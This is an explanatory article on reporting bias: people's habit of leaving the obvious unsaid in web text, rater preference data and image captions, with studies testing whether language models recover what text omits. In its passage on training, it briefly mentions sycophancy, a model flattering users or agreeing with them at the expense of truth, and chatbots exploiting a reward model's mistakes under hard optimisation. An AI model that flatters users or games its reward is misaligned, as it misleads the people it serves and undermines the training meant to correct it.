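# Reporting bias in human feedback and preference data used to train AI models

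## What reporting bias is and where it enters training data

Reporting bias is the gap between how often something is true or happens and how often people state it. People rarely mention breathing, which everyone does, but often write about murder, which is rare. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on text people have written and on people's judgements of the models' answers. If writers and judges leave the obvious unsaid, a model may learn it wrongly or not at all.

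Researchers have measured reporting bias in written text since at least 2013, and some have looked for it in image captions. Very few have studied it experimentally in judgements of model answers, so claims about that later stage of training rest mostly on results from related settings or on argument.

The term "reporting bias" has a different meaning in medicine. Cochrane, which publishes guidance for reviews of medical evidence, uses it for cases where the nature and direction of a study's results influence whether and how the findings reach readers.

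### Counting what people write about

The language researchers' sense of the term comes from Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), a paper about knowledge extraction, which uses software to collect general facts about the world from large amounts of text. People who built such software usually assumed that the more often a claim appeared, the more likely it was to be true. Sometimes this works. One program, Knext, extracted 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and only 126 of the reverse. But from the same texts, it extracted almost a million instances of "a person may have eyes" and fewer than 1,600 of "a person may have a spleen".

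To show how wide such gaps are, Gordon and Van Durme took counts from a Google dataset that lists how often short sequences of words occur in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. They set these counts beside the number of times Knext had extracted the matching claim from a separate collection of books, newswire, Wikipedia and blogs.

| Word or phrase | Occurrences in web text | Matching claims from Knext |
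|---|---|---|
| his/her/my/your eye(s) | 18,455,030 | 934,721 |
| his/her/my/your spleen | 47,216 | 1,568 |
| spoke | 11,577,917 | 372,042 |
| murdered | 2,843,529 | 16,890 |
| hugged | 610,040 | 11,453 |
| breathed | 725,034 | 41,215 |
| blinked | 390,692 | 21,973 |
| was late | 368,922 | 31,168 |
| was on time | 23,997 | 14 |

"Murdered" occurs almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" about fifteen times as often as "was on time". Yet breathing ranks ahead of murder in Knext's counts. Gordon and Van Durme attribute this at least in part to the program's filtering, which, for instance, discarded every claim about murder that didn't mention a victim. Software that processes text can evidently add its own distortion to the one already in the writing.

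Outcomes show the same pattern. Most races have at least as many losers as winners, yet "won the race" occurs 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430. Gordon and Van Durme suspected that the stigma of losing might explain this, so they also counted neutral phrases such as "ran the race" and "entered the race", and found only 22,512. Mentions of winning an Academy Award also outnumber mentions of being nominated for one, by 15,098 to 4,551, even though a nomination is supposed to be an honour. They also repeat a story from Douglas Lenat about Cyc, a large hand-built store of common knowledge, which at one point concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous because all the people from earlier times that it had entries for were famous.

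This is direct evidence of reporting bias in web text, though some of the counts are stronger evidence than others. The count for "breathed" includes cases where novelists used it to mean "whispered", and nobody has a worldwide total of hugs to compare with the 610,040. Gordon and Van Durme acknowledge that a full model of the bias would need real-world frequencies for everything one hopes to learn from text, and they claim only to show that large distortions exist.

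### Why the obvious goes unsaid

Gordon and Van Durme offer five hypotheses about what people state. They illustrate each with examples and do not test them.

The more expected something is, the less likely people are to make it the point of a sentence. We mention that a man has one leg or that a pencil is blue, but not that a man has two legs or that a pencil is yellow. People also don't write that they paid for a book and then owned it. But they do report what they care about, even when it is unsurprising. An account of a forest fire will mention homes and human deaths but not the chipmunks. Hair colour shows both tendencies, since "brown hair" is more frequent in text than "red hair" (594,997 to 382,989), but by far less than brown-haired people outnumber red-haired ones. A third hypothesis is that people also leave out unusual facts if they are trivial, such as a scratch on the left bicep.

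Fourth, the bias varies by genre. Sports pages over-report matches, and encyclopedias and novels leave out different things. Last, people hardly ever state some kinds of knowledge. They may be born with some of it or pick it up before they can talk, such as the fact that a solid object cannot be in two places at once or that a person cannot grab what is out of reach. They learn some of it along with the words themselves, such as the fact that dying entails becoming dead.

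The first hypothesis rests on an idea from the philosophy of language. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, described talk as a cooperative activity in which each person expects the others to contribute what the shared purpose requires. He broke this expectation down into maxims. Under the maxim of quantity, speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires, but should also follow the rule "Do not make your contribution more informative than is required." His analogy is a person mending a car who needs four screws and expects the helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. Telling readers that the man in a story has two legs would likewise give them more information than they need.

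The second half of the maxim leads people to leave the obvious unsaid, though Grice himself had doubts about it. He allowed that saying too much might merely waste time rather than be a failure to cooperate, and that a separate maxim, "be relevant", might already cover the problem. He also gave a reason to keep it, which is that hearers may look for a point in surplus information and be misled. This matters for reporting bias because it gives people a reason to omit the obvious beyond saving words. For example, describing a colleague as "sober today" suggests that the colleague is often drunk.

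Later work on language models adopts this explanation. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) treats reporting bias as the maxim of quantity applied to text, and holds that it affects nearly every dataset containing text. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) adds that people share most of their knowledge of the world, so repeating it wastes effort on both sides. Neither consideration explains why text mentions murder so often. Gordon and Van Durme name a second pressure, the wish to be interesting, which they regard as psychological or social rather than linguistic.

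The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* collects many serious objections to Grice's theory. People convey unstated meanings in private journals, where there is no conversation to cooperate in, and in interrogations, where the two sides have opposed aims. Writers also want to entertain, and cut dull details even when they are important. Finally, the reasoning from Grice's maxims that can explain why "some athletes smoke" suggests that not all do would also show that it suggests "not several", which it does not.

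Most of these objections concern how hearers work out what a speaker meant. The case for reporting bias requires only the weaker claim that writers usually leave out what their readers already know, and the word counts support that claim whether or not Grice's full theory holds. The objection about predicting too much still partly applies, because the maxim can explain an omission after the fact but doesn't predict how often people will omit a given thing.

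### A simple model and the crash figures

That missing figure can be written into a model. Suppose events come in several kinds. Let pᵢ be the share of real events that are of kind i, and let rᵢ be the reporting rate, the average number of times that people mention an event of that kind. The share of mentions that go to kind i is then

qᵢ = pᵢrᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ

How often a kind of event appears in text is proportional to how often it happens multiplied by the chance that it gets reported. The ratio between two kinds of event in text therefore equals their real ratio multiplied by the ratio of their reporting rates. If every kind of event were reported at the same rate, relative frequencies in text would match those in the world.

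Gordon and Van Durme don't give this formula, but one of their tables contains the numbers needed to apply it to vehicle crashes, for which they had official counts. They compared crashes in United States travel in 2006 with how often phrases such as "car crash" and "plane accident" occurred in the web data. The shares and the last column come from dividing their counts.

| | Crashes | Share of crashes | Mentions | Share of mentions | Mentions per crash |
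|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 97.7% | 1,748,832 | 66.7% | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 2.3% | 269,158 | 10.3% | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 0.002% | 603,933 | 23.0% | 7,276 |

Planes account for 83 of about 4.44 million crashes but almost a quarter of the crash mentions in text. There were some 52,000 car crashes for each plane crash, but there are only about three mentions of car crashes for each mention of a plane crash. Plane crashes therefore get roughly 18,000 times as many mentions per crash as car crashes. Motorcycle crashes are far more common than plane crashes but get less than half as many mentions.

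Only the ratios between the reporting rates in the last column matter, because a factor common to all three rows cancels. The rates themselves are not probabilities, since thousands of pages can cover one plane crash, and the web text also covers other years, other countries and films. The two sources match only loosely, but that cannot explain a gap this large. Even if the true number of plane crashes were twenty times higher, planes would still make up less than 0.04% of the total.

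Gaps on the same scale appear in news coverage, a related setting with better-matched figures. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from* compared US causes of death in 2023 with newspaper articles about them. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths and received 7% of the coverage. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was more than 18,000 times.

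Correcting the bias means dividing each count of mentions by its reporting rate, which has to come from a source outside the text. Here it came from transport statistics. The text alone gives only the product of real frequency and reporting rate, and many different combinations of the two would give the same product. In the extreme case, if people mentioned each kind of event at a rate inversely proportional to how common it is, every kind would appear equally often in text, and the counts would carry no information about real frequencies.

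### What more text does and does not fix

Suppose someone who knows nothing of transport statistics estimates the planes' share of crashes by sampling n mentions at random from text like this. The expected squared error of the estimate splits into two parts:

(q − p)² + q(1 − q)/n

The second part is random error, and it shrinks as n grows. With 1,000 mentions the estimate typically lands within about 1.3 percentage points of 23%. With a million mentions it lands within 0.04 points. The first part does not contain n. It comes from the distance between 23% and 0.002%, which is the same for a thousand mentions, a million or a trillion. With all 2.6 million mentions in the table, a conventional 95% confidence interval would run from about 22.98% to 23.09%, a very precise answer to the wrong question. (The calculation treats mentions as independent. Copied text on the web makes the random error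 larger than this and leaves the bias as it was.)

An evaluation of 480 Knext claims, which Gordon and Van Durme cite, provides limited direct evidence that repetition stops helping. Judges found claims more acceptable if Knext had extracted them at least twice rather than only once, but extractions beyond the second brought almost no improvement.

Survey researchers call the same problem the big data paradox. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared three surveys of first-dose COVID-19 vaccination with official figures. The two larger surveys had much smaller margins of error than a smaller, more traditional Axios-Ipsos poll, but were far more biased. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) describes an earlier framework by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng that splits the error into three terms: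 how strongly being in the data correlates with the thing measured, how much of the population the data miss, and how hard the quantity is to estimate. Even a small correlation can produce a large error in a very large dataset. These results concern survey responses, but they apply to text by analogy. A plane crash is far more likely than a car crash to be "in the data", which is a large correlation.

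Adding more text leaves the bias unchanged only if the new text is of the same kind. A collection with more police logs and insurance files would have different reporting rates, and by the hypothesis about genre its bias would also differ and might be smaller. Gordon and Van Durme's last hypothesis concerns knowledge that nobody states. Its reporting rate is close to zero, so even a thousand times as much text would contain almost no direct statements of it. Anything a model learns about it must come from indirect evidence, such as "both my legs hurt", which presupposes two legs. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, report that very large models overcome some types of the bias.

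### How a language model gets its training

Developers train a chatbot in stages, and people's omissions can affect each of them differently.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model receives a passage from a very large corpus and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). It is penalized more when it gave a lower probability to the token that actually came next. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over the whole corpus. A model that did this perfectly would reproduce the frequencies of the text. In the notation above, pretraining fits the model to q and does not use p.

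For predicting text, q is the right target. Gordon and Van Durme make this point about parsers, programs that work out the grammar of sentences. A parser needs data on how often "cat" is the subject of "meow", and the habits of actual cats are irrelevant to it. The error is to read the model's probabilities as estimates of what is likely in the world. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes this as a natural step, since modelling which events are plausible is so similar to modelling which sentences people write. It gives breathing as an example of an event whose plausibility differs from how likely people are to write about it.

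A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2026) describes giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model straight from pretraining, the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

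To get from one to the other, developers first train the model further on example questions with good answers to teach it the format. Then they collect preference data, which records which of two or more model answers a person, called a rater, judged better. Developers use judgements because most people can tell which of two answers they prefer, but few can write down a formula for a good one.

Raters cannot read every answer a model produces during training, so developers build a reward model to stand in for them. They take a language model, usually the one that has just learned the question-and-answer format, and train it on the preference data until it gives higher scores to the answers that raters chose. In the next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot being trained writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure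 shifts the chatbot's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers add limits to keep the chatbot from drifting too far from where it started, because the reward model only approximates what people want and optimising hard against it exploits its mistakes.

RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several techniques. Lambert describes methods that skip the separate reward model and train directly on the preference data, and a growing effort by developers to use reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Developers also use other AI models as judges in place of people, though how much the latest models rely on each kind of judgement is not public. Preferences still largely determine tone, style and the many other qualities of an answer that no program can check. These qualities are features, as are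 accuracy, length and politeness. A feature is a property of an answer that may affect whether a person prefers it.

### Where omission can enter

Reporting bias reaches a chatbot through written text before anyone has judged an answer. This is the best-documented route, with direct evidence in the counts above. The bias also reaches the reward model, which normally starts as a pretrained language model, so whatever the text left out is also missing from the system later trained on raters' choices. This second effect is an inference from how developers build reward models, and the counts do not measure it.

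Models that handle images learn from pictures paired with captions. Some captions come from the web, and others are written by annotators, people paid to write captions or labels for a dataset. Because readers can see the picture, caption writers can take even more for granted. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) found that colour words are common in LAION, a large collection of captioned images, but the words a model would need to reason about time, as in "before a game" or "before an exam", are scarce.

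There is less evidence for preference data, so what follows is largely argument. Someone decides which answers to compare before any rater sees them. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, reports that developers prefer to draw the pairs from the family of models they are currently training, and such answers tend to be similar. If both are in the user's own language, the rater's choice can't show that the user would have minded a foreign one. The usual formula for learning from comparisons depends only on the difference between two scores, so anything the answers share cancels out. People in this case had no chance to report the preference, which is different from declining to report it. A chosen answer is also only better than the one beside it, and Lambert notes that both may be wrong.

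Raters also leave information out. A rater may prefer an answer because it is accurate, because it is shorter, or for a reason they could not name, but the record usually includes only the choice. Anthropic's early interface let raters add notes and grade their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced the scale to a binary preference to train the reward model. The people who write the raters' instructions leave things out too. Lambert traces biases such as sycophancy, which is flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of the truth, to human tendencies that no one thinks to address in the guidelines.

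According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. This partly explains why there are so few direct experiments on reporting bias in preference data.

Users of a finished chatbot supply the remaining material through their prompts and button clicks. Grice's maxim applies to prompts as it does to other cooperative speech, so someone who asks for a dinner recipe does not add that the food should be safe to eat. Clicks can overrepresent strong reactions. Google's guidance for machine-learning developers gives an illustrative example of this bias, in which most of a website's book reviews come from people who loved or hated the book because readers without strong feelings are less likely to submit one. Many chatbots collect feedback through optional thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and there is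 little reason to expect someone who got a correct, unremarkable answer to press either.

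## Whether larger language models recover what text leaves out

Word counts show that text misrepresents the world, but a model trained on that text could be more or less accurate than the counts. To predict the next token well, a model has to learn grammar, context and much of what a passage implies, and some of this could let it infer facts that writers omit. It could also exaggerate the bias by treating what people write most often as even more typical than the counts suggest.

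Researchers have tested whether larger models recover what text leaves out since at least 2020, mostly with colours and simple events. On colour, small models did no better than word counts. Some much larger models did far better, though the margin depends on how researchers ask the question. These experiments are direct evidence about reporting bias in models trained on text, but none examines preference data.

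### The first tests, on small models

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated Gordon and Van Durme's comparisons, replacing raw counts with the plausibility that language models assign to actions, outcomes and properties. The models estimated common but rarely mentioned things better than the text alone would suggest, which Shwartz and Choi attributed to the models' ability to generalize. But they also overestimated very rare things, amplifying the bias in their training text. For example, a model might correct for how rarely writers mention breathing and still exaggerate how common murder is.

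*The World of an Octopus* points out that Shwartz and Choi took the true colours of objects from word pairs in Wikipedia, which are themselves subject to reporting bias. This part of the experiment was therefore circular, since a model could score well by reproducing the bias.

Models did better on a different kind of question in *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, by Weir, Poliak and Van Durme. The paper studied beliefs about everyday concepts that people hold without stating them, such as that dogs need walking. The researchers used people's responses in a psychological study to build prompts that listed a concept's properties, then checked whether models could name the concept. The models were very good at this. Asking for the colour of a banana is probably harder, because the model must produce the word that writers leave out, while these prompts already contained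 the unstated facts.

*The World of an Octopus* examined colour and avoided the circularity by collecting the answers from people. Its dataset, CoDa, covers 521 common objects. Annotators rated on a five-point scale how often each object appears in each of eleven basic colours, and the researchers converted the ratings into shares. Every batch included spinach, and the researchers rejected the batch if the annotator's ratings did not make spinach more than half green. CoDa therefore records what people believe about the objects' colours. The researchers had tried to measure colours from photographs but gave up, partly because lighting varies.

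They then sorted the objects by how concentrated the answers were. 198 objects, such as carrots, have a single typical colour, 208, such as apples, have two to four, and 115, such as shirts and cars, can be almost any colour. Comparing these groups shows whether people leave the obvious unsaid. In Google Books, a colour word precedes 5.6% of mentions of single-colour objects, 9.7% of mentions of objects with a few colours, and 20.3% of mentions of objects that can be any colour. The order is the same in Wikipedia, but the rates are lower. When writers do mention a colour, it is often the unusual one. For example, "green banana" is more than four times as frequent in Google Books as "yellow banana".

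The researchers had three families of models, GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT, complete sentences such as "Most bananas are ...". They tried several wordings for each object and counted only the one that gave the best result. For single-colour objects, picking the colour that most often precedes the noun in Google Books gave the right answer 43.9% of the time. The best RoBERTa model scored 42.9%, the best GPT-2 model 40.4% and the best ALBERT model 34.3%. The models' rankings of the colours agreed much better with the word counts than with people's rankings. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the average was 63 for the counts and 40 for people.

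*The World of an Octopus* concludes from this that training on text alone inherently limits what a model can learn, since nobody can remove reporting bias from the enormous amount of text required. That conclusion goes further than the results support, because accuracy within the GPT-2 family was still rising with size. Over all 521 objects, it rose from 27.1% for the smallest model to 36.1% for the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters. The largest model roughly matched word counts, which scored 36.3%, and the results don't show whether larger models would surpass them.

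Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) claimed in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* that making models larger would not help. They tested colour, shape, material, relative size and which objects appear together, and took the correct answers from people's annotations of images. They compared the base and large versions of BERT, trained only on text, and of Oscar, a related model trained on images and text.

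Zhang and colleagues' figures for BERT hardly support the claim. With ordinary prompts, the large version was more accurate than the base version on colour (30.3% against 11.7%), shape (28.4% against 6.7%) and material (35.7% against 30.0%). Oscar was the model whose large version did worse on all three. When Zhang and colleagues used a training procedure to find better prompts, large BERT still led on shape and material but fell well behind on colour, at 30.3% against 47.4%. That reversal is doubtful, because large BERT's colour results are identical to the decimal before and after the procedure, whereas every other model's accuracy on colour more than doubled. This could be a copying error or a failed run. Either way, a comparison between two sizes of a small model is weak evidence about models a thousand times larger.

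### The colour test on much larger models

Liu and colleagues tested T5, GPT-3 and PaLM models on CoDa. The models ranged from 350 million to 540 billion parameters, though the GPT-3 sizes are outside estimates because OpenAI had not disclosed them. They gave each model the opening "It is known that most bananas have the color", changing the object each time, and recorded the probability of each of the eleven colour words coming next. They counted the most probable word as the model's answer. They also ran the test with one or five completed examples before the question, each naming an object and the colour that annotators had rated most typical of it.

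The results below are for single-colour objects, where reporting bias should be most harmful. The last two columns are for prompts with five examples. They show how closely the model's ranking of the colours agrees with people's ranking and with the word counts, where 100 is again perfect agreement.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, five examples | Agreement with people | Agreement with word counts |
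|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 350 million | 20.2% | 19.7% | 21.7 | 42.3 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 1.3 billion | 30.8% | 32.3% | 35.0 | 50.3 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 39.9% | 53.5% | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 71.2% | 82.3% | 59.9 | 53.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 34.8% | 53.0% | 50.9 | 60.7 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 44.4% | 73.2% | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 53.0% | 80.8% | 63.1 | 57.0 |

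With five examples, the largest models were right more than 80% of the time, compared with 43.9% for the word counts. The last two columns show where their predictions diverged from the counts. The smaller models' predictions are closer to the counts than to human judgement, those of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM are equally close to both, and those of the two largest models are closer to human judgement. In the GPT-3 family, agreement with the counts first rises with size and then falls slightly. Liu and colleagues suggest that very small models haven't learned the word counts and that somewhat larger ones learn them better. Beyond a certain number of parameters, they suggest, further growth brings the predictions closer to human judgement but no closer to the counts.

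The shift from agreeing with the counts to agreeing with people depends on the examples. Without any, the largest PaLM agreed with people at 42.2 and with the counts at 65.6, and Davinci was also closer to the counts. Five examples cannot teach a model the colours of nearly two hundred objects, so PaLM's rise from 53.0% to 80.8% suggests that the information was already in its parameters and that the prompt without examples failed to bring it out. This makes sense because a model pretrained to continue text will by default continue it as writers do, and examples can show that the question calls for something else. Liu and colleagues leave the cause open, and part of the effect may be peculiar to PaLM, which also does badly without examples on an unrelated set of questions.

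If anything, the comparison with the older models favoured the older ones. *The World of an Octopus* credited each small model with its best result from ten wordings per object, whereas Liu and colleagues used a single wording. Given the same single wording and no examples, the best small model, RoBERTa, scored 7.3% over all objects, slightly below the 9% expected from random guessing. The remaining errors also look mild. In a sample of ten of PaLM's mistakes on single-colour objects, nine involved ambiguous cases, such as calling mangoes yellow where the annotators had said orange. Only one, a red picnic basket, was clearly wrong. If the sample is typical, 80% is close to the best score this test allows.

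The models could have seen the answers during training, but Liu and colleagues think this unlikely. Davinci's training data ended in June 2021, and CoDa appeared that October. The training data of the three smaller GPT-3 models ended in October 2019, so Davinci had newer text as well as more parameters, and the GPT-3 rows don't isolate the effect of size. The PaLM rows show the same improvement and are better evidence, because models within a family generally share their training data.

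Liu and colleagues note that the word counts come from Google Books and Wikipedia and may differ from those in the models' training text, but they doubt that the difference could explain scores of 80%. A more serious problem they raise is that the counts only cover phrases of two or three words in which the colour comes directly before the object. This method picks up some irrelevant phrases. Zhang and colleagues found that the top colour for penguins in their own Wikipedia data was blue, because "blue penguin" is the name of a species. The method also misses useful passages, such as a cookery book's advice to wait until green bananas have turned yellow. Larger models may simply be better at retaining longer passages like this, in which case they recalled colours that the text did state but the counts missed.

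### How text can reveal what nobody states

A model can also learn something that no sentence in its training text states. The explanation that follows is an argument, as nobody in these experiments traced a correct answer back to the training sentences it was learned from.

Some sentences take a fact for granted, as "both my legs hurt" does with the number of legs people have. A model that predicts "both" before "my legs" and "all" before "my fingers" has picked up some information about bodies from such sentences. Other sentences report exceptions. In "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", the word "but" signals that the outcome was unexpected. Few people would write "I dropped the glass, but it broke." The rule that dropped glasses usually break is therefore easiest to see in reports of the exceptions, which are the cases people tend to mention.

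Writers also mark how general a claim is, with words such as "most", "some" and "few". Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may have learned what these words mean, and that writers seldom use "most" when they describe an unusual colour. If so, a model could learn from "most bananas are yellow" that yellow is the typical colour, however often its training text mentions green bananas. They tested part of this idea by changing one word in the prompt for Davinci and giving no examples. Over all objects, the model gave the typical colour 55.5% of the time when the prompt contained "most", 46.3% with no such word, 27.3% with "some", 22.5% with "few" and 14.0% with "no". Davinci evidently responds to these words in roughly the right way, but the test doesn't show that it learned the colours of objects from sentences containing these words.

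This can help explain why the number of parameters matters. How often words appear next to each other is the crudest regularity in text, and even a small model can learn it. Clues such as "both" and "but" are weaker and more scattered, and each improves the model's predictions only a little. A model with more parameters can learn more of them.

The same clues can establish that glasses usually break or that yellow is the usual colour of bananas, but they rarely give a number. "Most crashes involve cars" would be true whether the share was 60% or 97.7%. For numbers, a model depends on someone having written them down. People publish transport statistics, so a model may well give the correct figure when asked. It may still assign too high a probability to "plane" when it continues a story about a crash, because there it draws on how often people mention each kind of crash.

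### Impossible events and merely unlikely ones

Evidence on events is less encouraging than evidence on colour. *Event knowledge in large language models* describes tests of five models on pairs of sentences. A model passed if it gave the more plausible sentence the higher probability. In 128 of the pairs, swapping the nouns made the event impossible or nearly so, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In another 129, the swap only made the event unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

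The models chose correctly in 93% to 98% of the first set and in 74% to 84% of the second. People scored 100% and 95%, and guessing would give 50%. When the researchers tested a wider range of model sizes, accuracy on unlikely events rose steadily with the number of parameters, but the largest model, MPT with 30 billion parameters, reached only 84%. In a separate set of 395 pairs, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", the models scored between 86% and 93% and people 99%. Those pairs don't depend on reversing the roles of two people, so confusion about who did what to whom can't fully explain the models' errors.

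The paper suggests reporting bias as one possible explanation. Writers almost never describe laptops buying teachers, so a model correctly gives such sentences a low probability. But writers do describe unusual events, perhaps often enough to make them appear as probable as the routine events that nobody mentions.

Some of the errors are hard to explain by overreporting. Four of the five models preferred "The trainee taught the craftsman" to the reverse, and it seems doubtful that trainees who teach craftsmen are overreported. The models may instead have learned a rule close to grammar, such as that only people and animals buy things. That rule excludes a laptop as the buyer, but such rules don't help when both participants are people. The probability a model gives a sentence also depends heavily on things unrelated to plausibility, such as how common its words are. Human ratings of sentences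 and their near-synonymous versions correlated at 0.90, while the models' scores correlated at between 0.27 and 0.56.

A sentence's probability may therefore understate what the model has learned, as PaLM's answers without examples apparently did. To check, the researchers trained simple classifiers to separate plausible from implausible sentences using the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. The classifiers matched the best achievable accuracy for impossible events in the later stages of processing, but mostly fell short for unlikely events. The weakness seems to come at least partly from what these models learned, so better questions alone might not remove it.

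The paper also compares the models with blind people, who learn about colour largely from what others say. Citing earlier research, it notes that blind people's beliefs about the typical colours of animals are consistent with the poor information sighted people's language gives about them. Reporting bias can apparently affect any learner that depends on other people's descriptions. Yet blind people acquire many other visual concepts successfully, so the comparison also supports the argument about indirect evidence. How much a learner can recover seems to depend on the kind of fact.

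### Facts about what is not the case

People have even less reason to state obvious negatives, such as that lions don't live in the ocean. This creates a difficulty for a model, since a claim can be rare in text either because everyone knows it, like "bananas are yellow", or because it is false, like "bananas are made of glass". A model that treated rare statements as improbable would be right about the false claim but would also treat the obvious one as improbable.

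Even collections meant to record common knowledge have this gap. *UnCommonSense* (2022) reports that large ones consist almost entirely of positive statements, for example that gorillas are mammals and live in forests. In response, the paper provides a dataset of more than six million negative statements about some 8,000 everyday concepts.

In *Negated Complementary Commonsense using Large Language Models*, Rezaei and Reformat (2023) hypothesize that web text biases models towards likely scenarios because it mostly answers positive questions, such as how to do something or where to go. In their tests, models had difficulty with questions about how something could not happen, and tended to give plausible answers when the question called for implausible ones. Instructions and worked examples improved the results, especially when the examples included the reasoning. This improvement again suggests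 that the form of the question accounts for part of the failure, though the attribution to web text remains a hypothesis.

Language models can generate false claims that they reject when asked about them directly. In an experiment described in *Can large language models generate salient negative statements?* (2023), models that had to write sentences around a given set of words produced "Lions live in the ocean", but the same models answered "No" when asked whether lions live in the ocean. In the paper's own study, models had to list negative facts worth mentioning, and they did worse on everyday concepts than on encyclopedic subjects. This is consistent with people writing down fewer negative facts about everyday things, but it doesn't establish that as the cause.

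### Tests of current models

None of these experiments covers a model released in 2025 or 2026. The colour results for PaLM and GPT-3 date from 2022, and the newest model in *Event knowledge in large language models* is from 2023. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, a 2026 paper about images and captions, says in its review of earlier work that researchers overcame the problem in text by building large collections of commonsense statements to supply the missing information. It reports no test of this on current text-only models. The collections it cites date from 2019, and MPT still showed the problem four years later.

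Current chatbots would very probably do well on CoDa. The largest models of 2022 already scored near the top of what the test can measure, and developers now train chatbots to answer questions directly, which should provide much of the benefit that PaLM got from the five examples. But a high score would mean less today, because the dataset has been public since 2021 and a newer model may have trained on the answers.

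It is less clear whether Shwartz and Choi's other finding, that models overestimate very rare things, holds for larger models. The colour test provides little evidence, because a model can rank yellow first for bananas and still badly misjudge how many bananas are green. The sentence pairs are more relevant, but they only check which of two events a model treats as more likely. A proper test would need real frequencies, such as official crash figures. It would ask a model what share of crashes involve planes, then measure how often planes crash in stories the same model writes when the prompt doesn't mention statistics. If the direct answer were accurate but the stories overrepresented plane crashes, the model would have learned the true figure from text and also kept the writers' bias.

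## What people leave out of image captions, and whether more data helps

Image captions are the best-measured case of people omitting the obvious while producing training data, because anyone can compare a caption with its picture to see what was left out. There is no similar way to check a novel or a news story against everything its author could have mentioned. Vision-language models, which match images with text or answer questions about an image, learn from captioned pictures.

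People who write captions rarely say where things are, how many there are, what is absent, or what happens before and after. One family of models trained on such captions barely improved on three of these four points as researchers added data and parameters. But annotators often supply this information when asked. Some newer models also do well on position and number, though their developers have not disclosed why. These findings are direct evidence about captions, but only a related case for preference data.

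### Present in the picture, absent from the caption

In *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) measured what captions leave out in COCO, a Microsoft dataset in which each image has five captions and separate labels for its objects. The most under-reported of 73 kinds of object appeared in captions only about half as often as in the images. Many of the unmentioned objects were small. Captioners also left out typical properties, for example calling a yellow Vespa yellow but not yellow bananas.

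An ordinary classifier that learns from such captions will predict what a person would mention. Misra and colleagues wanted to know what was in the picture, so they split the prediction in two. If v is the probability that a thing is present, r₁ the probability that a person mentions it when it is present, and r₀ the probability that a person mentions it when it is not, then the probability of a mention is

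h = r₁v + r₀(1 − v)

This resembles the earlier model of reporting rates, but the rates now depend on the image. For example, a captioner is more likely to mention a fence between a person and a bear than a fence at a football match.

As with word counts, the captions alone cannot separate v from the reporting rates. Misra and colleagues began training on the assumption that people mention whatever is present, then let the model relax that assumption. They checked the result against object labels that they had not used in training. A score of 100 would mean that every image containing an object ranked above every image without it. The ordinary method scored 63.7, their method 66.8, and a model trained on the true labels 76.3. Modelling the omissions therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between the ordinary method and the model trained on true labels.

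Captioners mention absent things even more rarely. van Miltenburg, Morante and Elliott (2016), in *Pragmatic factors in image description*, found negating words in 0.56% of the captions in Flickr30K, another captioned dataset, and in 0.54% of those in COCO. More than half of the Flickr30K cases reported that something expected was missing, and almost a third were about people without shirts. When an image did have a caption with a negation, usually only one of its five captioners had used one.

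### Position, number, absence and time

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, by Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, is the most thorough study of these omissions. The researchers used Grice's maxims and other work in linguistics to predict four things that captioners would leave out, then looked for them in training data.

The first is position. Someone who sees a cat and a dog will probably write "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" gives one animal undue importance and doesn't make clear whose left is meant. People do describe position when one object is a natural landmark for the other, but by default they write that a poster is above a bed rather than that the bed is under the poster.

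Captioners also avoid counting, because it takes effort and "six cats" gives most readers little more information than "a group of cats". They have even less reason to mention what is absent, since a picture of a cat and a dog also lacks parrots and countless other things, and people take longer to process negative sentences. Captioners also leave out what happened before or after the picture, either because it is obvious, as when a boy throws a ball that will come down, or because they don't know.

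All four omissions depend on what the caption is for. If the writer knew that the cat was newly adopted and that the reader wanted to hear about it, the writer might well mention where the cat was sitting. People who caption images for a dataset usually have no such reader in mind.

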